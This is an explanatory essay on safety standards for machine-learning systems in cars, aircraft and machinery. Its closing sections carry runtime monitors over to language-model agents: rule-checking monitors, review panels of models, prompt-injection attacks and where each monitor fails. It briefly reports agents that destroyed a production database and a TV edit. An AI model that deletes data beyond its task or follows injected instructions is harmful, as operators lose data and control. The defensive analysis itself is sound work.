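IEC 61508 has a similar rule for factories and process plants. If developers don't build a control system to the safety standard, they may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. To meet a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a separate safety function must prevent 99% of the resulting accidents, which corresponds to SIL 2 if it rarely has to act. This calculation would not apply to a learned driver that caused a dangerous situation every 100 hours, because the safety function would have to act far too often. The safety function would instead have to fail dangerously less often than once in ten million hours,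 which is SIL 3.

ISO 26262 also gives developers some flexibility with Trapp's cruise control, which needs level C in the city and level B on the highway. They have to apply level C everywhere only if they combine the two safety goals into one. If they kept the goals separate, the part that decides which goal applies would need level C.

### The technical report on AI and functional safety

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed AI directly in TR 5469, published in 2024. India has adopted the identical text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). As a technical report, it gives guidance and sets no requirements. It proposes an example scheme that classifies AI by its role, from usage level A1 to D. Applied to the designs in earlier sections, the scheme might look like this:

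| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | A learned detector whose range sets the speed limit | No |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, makes no automatic decisions | A learned monitor that only reports faults | No |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | Machine learning that builds a risk model | No |
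| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Trapp's counter-player | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Software that plans the order of deliveries | Possible |

The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II can meet them partly, and additional methods cover the rest. For Class III, no sufficient methods were known when the report appeared. Deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. A Class III component can therefore be used only at level D, where existing standards are enough because the component can't affect the safety function.

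TR 5469 favors a robust architecture over improving the AI alone. Its options include a non-AI backup with a monitor that switches to it, as in Simplex; a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions; and several AI components that vote. The monitor may use AI too, but developers then have to consider how independent it is of the component it checks. The report also warns that simple limits can be so restrictive that the AI merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI.

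The line between levels C and D matters for adaptive systems because AI at level C may not learn in service. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A learned driver behind a Simplex switch does this, even if a hypervisor keeps it from interfering with the switch, so on a strict reading it belongs at level C. But the report also gives separation by a hypervisor as an example of level D, so an assessor could place the driver there instead.

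In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the report, Ladkin (2024) writes that how to verify learned subsystems in safety-critical applications is an open question. Developers have to answer it at level A1 but not at level D.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Its planned scope includes using non-AI safety functions to keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page by the German standards body DIN. DIN lists the first part as a project. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. In a conference abstract, the safety consultancy exida says the path to safe AI systems is longer than initially expected and asks whether the proposed methods are adequate or crucial ones are still missing.

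### A standard for bounding aircraft software

Of these texts, ASTM F3269 comes closest to approving the Simplex architecture outright. ASTM International, a US standards body, first published it in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and broadened it in 2021. It describes how to limit the behaviour of an aircraft that contains a "complex function", one that developers can't fully verify by ordinary methods. As in Simplex, a monitor and a switch can hand control to a recovery function.

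Developers build the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the assurance level the hazard requires, and can build the complex function to a lower one. This is the same division as level D plus ordinary quality management. A manufacturer that follows the standard still has to persuade the aviation authority that the method suits its aircraft and that the recovery function works from every state in which it might take over.

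### Three standards for cars

Car developers have to combine several standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 complements ISO 26262 by covering functional insufficiencies, where a system works as designed but not well enough. The Uber crash in Tempe was an example. ISO 21448, published in 2022, lists restricting a function or its operating conditions as one way to reduce such risks, so a vehicle that slows down in fog fits this approach.

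ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds a development process for the AI itself. It applies when AI contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). Developers derive requirements for the AI from the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses found during operation. An AI component with no safety credit would have to meet fewer requirements, but developers would first have to show that it doesn't contribute to the risk.

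None of these standards sets an acceptable error rate for a pedestrian detector. Work on measurement is at an early stage. In June 2026, ISO began work on DIN's technical report *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. In September, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) announced an international standard project, led jointly by China and the US, that would set quantitative indicators and cover monitoring in operation. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that autonomous driving may have at most one failure incident per 10,000 hours, and that developers must divide this allowance among AI subsystems and scenarios.

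That is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times the car target of 10⁻⁷. The two figures may count different things, because not every incident is dangerous. If Li's figure counted only dangerous failures, it would be far too lenient for this purpose.

ISO 26262 is also under revision. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would not appear until 2027.

### European law on machines that learn

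The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It sets general safety requirements, and standards supply the technical details. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards, but the EU recognises some of them as "harmonised". If a machine follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements that standard covers.

The regulation requires an organisation called a notified body to independently assess certain safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, interpret this as covering only systems that continue to learn in use. Under this interpretation, the requirement does not cover a neural network that stops learning before sale, even though nobody can fully verify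 such a network either.

Such a network may still need an independent assessment for another reason. Wolny and colleagues consider a machine that uses AI to detect people near it. If the detector continues to learn, a notified body must assess it. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can avoid that assessment only by following a suitable harmonised standard, which may not exist.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. This is consistent with Trapp's view that people should decide which risks are acceptable. A tractor that selects one of several approved guarantees does not change the rules, but one that learned its own safe distance from bystanders could violate the regulation.

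The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI. In its original form, it classifies AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an independent assessment. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records, control the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. The act mentions backup and fail-safe plans for robustness, so a trusted controller can help to meet that requirement.

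In the 2024 text, "safety component" includes a component whose failure endangers people, even if it has no safety function. A learned driver without safety credit could therefore qualify. To argue that it doesn't, a manufacturer would have to show that the conventional part prevents the driver's failures from endangering anyone.

Cars, aircraft and tractors have their own approval laws, and the act's high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly. Instead, the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under the approval laws.

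In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July and amended the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the law on aviation safety. The law firm Freshfields reports that the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The general date had been August 2026, but the harmonised standards that providers needed weren't going to be ready.

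Published accounts differ on how the AI Act applies to machinery. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that a provisional agreement in May exempted machinery from being regulated under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, whereas Freshfields gives machinery as an example of a product with the 2028 deadline. A&O Shearman writes that the final text keeps the main compromises from May, so the exemption probably survived in some form. The Machinery Regulation's own date matters more to a manufacturer planning a learned safety function, because it comes first.

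### Safety cases

When no standard lists exactly what to do, a manufacturer can write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Adler and Kläs, writing for KAN, give a simple example. The claim that a product is safe depends partly on the claim that its electrical hazard is under control. That claim depends on the power cable being undamaged, which depends on adequate insulation. Each step can also rest on assumptions, such as that the user is experienced, and the lowest-level claims need evidence.

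Several newer standards centre on safety cases. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products with a focus on road vehicles, helps assessors check whether a safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. Developers can cite compliance with ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 in the argument. VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule for autonomous systems in any industry, uses safety cases at three levels, from the overall solution down to individual technical parts. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires a safety argument for the AI. By contrast, Wolny and colleagues found that IEC 61508, TR 5469 and the machinery standard ISO 13849 don't cover safety cases.

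This freedom lets developers argue for designs that the standards' writers did not foresee, including dynamic risk management, but it also makes the arguments harder to judge. Wolny and colleagues report that researchers haven't agreed on how to structure such arguments and that empirical evidence for their value is weak. A notified body may also reject an argument that follows the guidance.

Developers can make an argument more reliable by looking for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build these into their templates, so that developers who make a claim about testing, for example, must answer the objection that the tests covered too few situations. For the delivery vehicle, a defeater might be that the monitor and the detector both fail in low sun.

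### Keeping the safety case valid after release

A safety case contains assumptions that may be wrong or stop being true. Developers can monitor them with safety performance indicators, which are measurements linked to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt, and the developers have to investigate.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's safety case assumes that its safety layer brakes hard no more than once in 1,000 hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving ten hours a day covers 30,000 hours in a month, so the developers would expect 30 hard brakings at the maximum rate. At that rate, a count of 45 or more would occur by chance in about 0.6% of months, so it would be a good reason to investigate.

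Serious injuries would be too rare to be a good indicator for this fleet. At the target rate of one in ten million hours, the fleet would cause an average of 0.003 a month. Even if the vehicles were ten times as dangerous, the first serious injury would take almost three years on average. Developers therefore need indicators that change before anyone gets hurt. However, these indicators reveal only the problems they measure. For example, if a detector missed people without triggering the brakes, the count would not change.

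A dynamic safety case connects such measurements to the argument and updates it as new evidence arrives. Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions*, a page about the institute's services, describes monitors generated automatically from the safety argument and triggers that make developers revise the argument when the model or its data change. The page reports no results from a fleet. A ConSert also responds to evidence during operation, but it selects an approved guarantee within moments, whereas revising a safety case can require people to examine new data and change the argument.

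Trapp proposes starting to gather evidence before an update, an approach he calls predictive assurance. Developers write the safety argument for a future release and identify the missing evidence. The current release then collects that evidence by running the new software silently in shadow mode.

Suppose the current release drives at up to 30 km/h in rain, and the next one should drive at 50 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 31 m to stop, so the new detector must find pedestrians at least that far away. The detector first runs in rain without controlling the vehicle, which records how far away each pedestrian is when the detector first reports them. Other sensors check these detections once the vehicle is closer. If none of 300 independent pedestrians is detected late, meaning closer than 31 m, the developers can claim with 95% confidence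 that at most about 1% of detections are late.

This evidence concerns the detector, but the release changes how the whole vehicle behaves. Images taken at 30 km/h have less motion blur than images taken at 50 km/h. The silent software's decisions are also never carried out, so their consequences can't be observed. If the software would have changed lanes, for example, the vehicle records nothing about the traffic it would have met in the new lane. Shadow mode can therefore supply only part of the evidence, and developers still need simulation and driving tests for the rest.

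Too little data is also a problem. Trapp's slides give the car industry a cycle time of 10 to 14 days. If 100,000 cars each ran the new software for an hour a day, they would gather 1.4 million hours in 14 days. With no dangerous failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 20 times the car target. Showing that the software meets the target this way would take more than two million cars. Developers with smaller fleets would have to use evidence from earlier releases and argue that it still applies.

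### Can an assessor approve behaviour that will change?

The answer depends on what the machine changes. If it only selects among fixed speed limits or guarantees, an assessor can examine each one in advance, along with the conditions for selecting it. This can be a lot of work, but it is ordinary verification. A machine that learns in service is harder to approve because the assessor cannot examine a version that doesn't exist yet.

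The introduction to TR 5469 objects that if a model keeps improving in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what developers tested, so the tests become weaker evidence of safety. The model may also become better in common situations and worse in rare, dangerous ones, because it sees far more of the common ones. The experiment by Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli showed that retraining can also make a monitor less effective.

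The other side can point to the Simplex proof, which holds for any behaviour of the untrusted controller. If the proof's assumptions are true, an assessor can approve the trusted part once, and the untrusted controller may then learn any behaviour. Under the AI Act, a system that continues to learn also doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented for the first one. A provider could, for instance, specify which parameters may change and within what range.

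Developers can also ask an assessor to approve the process for making changes. Bloomfield and colleagues provide an argument template for this, with claims that each agreed change is adequate and that developers implement and deploy it correctly. This approach suits updates that people check before release, but it gives much weaker assurance for a vehicle that retrains itself on the road, because nobody examines the new version before the vehicle uses it.

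The two sides agree that something must stay fixed. The Simplex argument is sound where a conventional part can keep the machine safe whatever the AI does and can step in without causing harm. A delivery vehicle doesn't fully meet these conditions, because its lidar misses some hazards and hard braking can injure people. Its safety therefore depends partly on how well the learned software drives, which can change as the software learns.

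Refusing changes also has a downside. Kindermann (2025), the author of *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, is a safety manager at a sensor manufacturer and follows the work on TS 22440. He expects that after an accident today he would have to defend using AI in a safety function, but that one day he might have to defend not using it, if it would have prevented the accident. The same could apply to an update that developers hold back for lack of evidence.

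Developers can retrain the detector at the factory instead of letting vehicles learn on the road. An assessor can then examine a single fixed version before developers release it to every vehicle. If the detector starts to fail in an unusual snowfall, the vehicles cannot learn to handle it that day, but they can slow down or stop.

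## Can the same approach bound language models and software agents?

A language model by itself only produces text. When developers connect it to tools, it becomes a software agent that can send emails, issue refunds or change a server's settings. Nobody can show that it will always do this safely, so engineers can treat it as an untrusted component, like the pedestrian detector. A monitor then checks each command before it runs, much like a Simplex switch or a shield.

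The Simplex design is easy to copy, but its proofs are hard to carry over to a new system. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for the advice language models give in industrial plants, borrows Simplex's separation and acknowledges that it doesn't inherit the formal guarantees.

### What replaces physics and brakes

Physics limits what can go wrong in a car before the next check, so the untrusted controller can keep driving until the gap ahead approaches the braking distance. A software agent has no comparable margin, since its next command could delete a database even when everything looks normal. The monitor therefore has to check every command before it runs.

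If the software controls a physical system, engineers can sometimes still calculate the consequences of its commands. *SiLR* (2026) simulates one step of each command a language model proposes and compares the measurable violations before and after that step. This approach is close to earlier work on power grids. A general command line has no equations for calculating a command's consequences in this way.

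However, software has access rights, so an operating system can block a deletion no matter how the agent words the request. Most commands can also wait for a monitor to check them. An email can usually go out four seconds late, but a monitor that took four seconds to decide would be useless in a car at 50 km/h, which travels 56 m in that time.

The simplest fallback is to refuse the command. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds others, such as pausing the agent, restricting what it may do or asking a person. Refusal usually leaves everything as it was, which makes it safer than braking in traffic. But if the monitor stops an agent halfway through moving customer records, both copies may be incomplete, and refusing to restart a crashed server prolongs the outage.

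Unlike a collision, some software actions can be reversed. *GoEX* (2024) suggests, for example, that the system running the agent save a copy of each email before deleting it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes, and reversing effects outside the system, such as a payment, was rarer still. Rolling back can also cause harm. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat a request in a slightly different form, which the server treats as new. Researchers have demonstrated double payments after rollbacks.

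The largest difference is how precisely engineers can describe harm. A collision is easy to define, whereas the same refund can be correct for one customer and fraudulent for another. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that most agent benchmarks don't state any verifiable safety requirements. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, and proposes probabilistic guarantees.

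### The trouble with "guardrails"

Developers call almost any safeguard for a language model a guardrail. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) introduces a paper that questions whether the idea of AI guardrails is too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. Two standard tools in that field are the hierarchy of controls and layers of protection.

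The hierarchy ranks measures by how little they depend on anyone behaving correctly. For an agent that clears out old files, it might look like this, from strongest to weakest:

1. Don't connect the agent to the system that holds the backups.
2. Replace its command line with a function that can only move files to an archive.
3. Have a separate program block dangerous commands.
4. Tell the agent not to delete backups, or have a person approve each deletion.

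Developers might call any of the last three a guardrail, but an instruction works only if the model follows it. A road guardrail, by contrast, is a physical barrier that engineers test with vehicles of known weight and speed.

Layers of protection are measures that each work when the others fail. A second language model that checks the first adds little protection if the same misleading text can fool both, because their failures are then dependent.

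### Explicit rules: LEANGUARD

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's commands against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. In an online shop, for instance, an order must belong to the customer who wants to change it, and the customer must have confirmed that exact change. The monitor looks up these facts in the shop's database and its own log. If a hidden instruction causes the agent to act as if the customer has agreed, the monitor still finds no confirmation. *NOMOS* (2026) also ignores the model's claims.

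A command runs only if it meets four conditions:

- At least one rule permits it.
- It satisfies every requirement that applies.
- No rule forbids it.
- The check itself produces no error, such as a missing record.

Sankar and colleagues prove that the monitor allows a command exactly when the written policy does. If the monitor has true information and every command with consequences passes through it, the agent cannot make a change that the policy forbids. As with Simplex, this holds no matter how badly the agent behaves.

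The proof does not show that the policy is right. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly notes that its own rules are deterministic but may be incomplete. For LEANGUARD, a language model helped draft the rules and people corrected them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of such checks depends as much on what the monitor's log records as on what the rules can express.

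In a test, five Qwen language models handled simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 runs without the monitor, and none with it. That result is expected from the proof, because the monitor uses the same rules that define which changes are forbidden.

A more independent measure came from a language model that judged the runs against the full written policy. It flagged violations in 9.7% of runs without the monitor and 6.5% with it. Some of the remaining cases were the judge's mistakes, and others involved requirements that the rules didn't cover.

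The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the monitor and 70.9% when its refusals identified the broken rule, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed 68.9% when it refused without explanation. A monitor can also help an agent succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which blocking a forbidden change prevented an error that would have made the task impossible.

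In a second test, attackers gave the agents harmful instructions directly. The monitor cut the success rate of these attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents were allowed to read records but not change them. Much of the protection therefore came from preventing the agents from doing their job. Telecom was an exception because its ordinary tasks rarely required changes. The success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

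LEANGUARD blocks general command-line instructions because it cannot determine what they would do. It doesn't check what the agent writes to people. Attacks that did harm through text still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without LEANGUARD. No rule can check whether medical advice is sound the way a rule can check who owns an order.

### A panel of models: Semantic Quorum Assurance

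*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses dangerous changes to cloud systems that no rule forbids. In one example, an agent has to free up disk space and finds a folder of backups called "active". The agent takes the name to mean that the backups are still in progress and deletes the folder, which holds the database's only current restore points. The agent has permission to delete files there, and the command is valid.

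Similar mistakes happen in practice. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one and destroyed its database. Backups saved only part of the data.

Under He and Yu's scheme, the agent can only submit a proposal. The proposal specifies the resource, the operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and includes the evidence the agent used. A panel of two, four or seven language models then votes on it. Each model has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and none can change the system. Votes from reviewers that have been reliable count for more, and some reviewers have a veto.

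The size of the panel and the approval it must reach depend on how serious the consequences could be. The basic score is

max(B × P, γI, λD)

where *B* is how much of the system the change affects, *P* the level of privilege it needs, *I* how irreversible it is and *D* how sensitive the data is. The weights γ and λ are set in advance. Because the formula takes the maximum, an irreversible deletion can score highly even if it affects only one file. Missing or outdated evidence raises the score further.

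He and Yu prove that no change can happen without a valid proposal and enough valid votes from the correct panel. The proof assumes that every change passes through the gate that checks the votes, that the gate works correctly and that nobody has stolen the signing keys. It does not show that an approved change is safe, which depends on the reviewers' judgement.

To measure that judgement, He and Yu used invented scenarios, partly based on public incidents. The test included 120 unsafe changes and 250 safe ones, and each ran five times:

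| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel using different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Adding reviewers did not help by itself, since the panel whose members all used one model did no better than an agent checking its own work. The mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes in a simulation where its members always failed together.

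The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials, but those trials covered only 120 different scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, a type of unsafe change that the panel always approved could make up 2.5% of all unsafe changes and still have a 5% chance of being missing from the sample.

The way He and Yu labelled the scenarios is a bigger limitation. A program labelled changes as unsafe by applying fixed conditions to the system's state, the proposal and the evidence, and the two authors then checked the labels. An explicit rule with the same information could therefore have caught most of the unsafe changes. The fixed rules in the test did badly partly because they received only the request and some basic data about it. The panel is meant to catch dangers that nobody has written a rule for, and the test provides little evidence about whether it can.

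### A running estimate of risk: CENTRY

LEANGUARD and the panel judge one action at a time. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) instead proposes estimating an AI system's risk throughout its operation and adjusting the system's limits to match, which is close to dynamic risk management. It divides the risk among the system's data, hardware and AI model, and gives each a budget.

The program observes only what goes into the system and what comes out. It predicts the next exchange, compares the prediction with what happens and updates its estimate of each risk. If a risk is too high, the program can disable a doubtful data source, reduce the available computing power or require human approval.

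Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with invented figures for an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The assistant usually answers cautiously, so the program assigns a probability of only 4% to a confident answer without sources. Such an answer has a "surprise" of −ln 0.04 ≈ 3.2, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 2.5. The alarm only prompts an investigation, because an unusual answer may be harmless. Separately, the program puts the probability of a raised data risk at 97.7%. Because this is above 90%, the program applies the strictest measure, which disables the doubtful source and requires two approved sources to agree.

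In the main safety theorem, the program estimates the probability *p* that a component will exceed its risk budget at a future step. Suppose the true probability is never more than ε above *p*, and the program keeps *p* + ε within a fixed allowance for each component and step. If the allowances add up to at most δ, every component stays within budget throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

With three components, 100 steps and δ = 1%, splitting δ equally gives each component an allowance of 0.01/300, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, per step. By the 3/n rule, confirming a probability that low would take about 90,000 independent observations without a violation. But nobody can directly observe whether the risk from a dataset has exceeded its budget, so it is unclear what engineers would count.

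Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that they have not tested CENTRY experimentally and that all its guarantees are conditional. The theorem is sound, but they have not shown that its assumptions hold for any real system.

### An agent that may restart servers but not delete data

Suppose a company uses an agent to keep its online shop running. The agent may restart servers but must not delete data.

The company first gives the agent's account permission only to read measurements and restart servers. If the agent tries to delete a database, the cloud system blocks the attempt, whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction hidden in a log file. This guarantee does not depend on any model's judgement, but it does require correctly configured permissions and no other route to the data, such as a password with wider rights that the agent could find on a server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised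 AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

The permissions block delete commands, but a restart can also erase data that some servers keep in memory or on temporary disks. The company can add a rule that the agent may restart a server only if that server's data is stored permanently and two other servers are healthy. A monitor like LEANGUARD can enforce the rule reliably, as long as the company's list of servers is correct. The monitor also has to count restarts already in progress, or the agent could shut down several servers at once.

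Some dangerous restarts will still satisfy the rule. For example, a server might be in the middle of a repair that is recorded only in an engineer's message. The company could have a panel of models review each restart, but this protection depends on the models' judgement.

If the agent proposes 200 restarts a week and 2% of them are dangerous in ways the rule misses, the panel has to catch four a week. If it wrongly approves 0.3% of these, the rate He and Yu measured, it would let through one dangerous restart about every 83 weeks. If its members always failed together, it would approve 8.4%, or one about every three weeks. The company can't know in advance which figure is closer for its own servers.

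The same approach can limit the damage from both language models and software agents. For example, if an agent may restart only one server at a time and at most three an hour, a wrong approval affects one server, and engineers have time to notice before the next restart. The cloud system can enforce these limits without checking whether each restart is a good idea.
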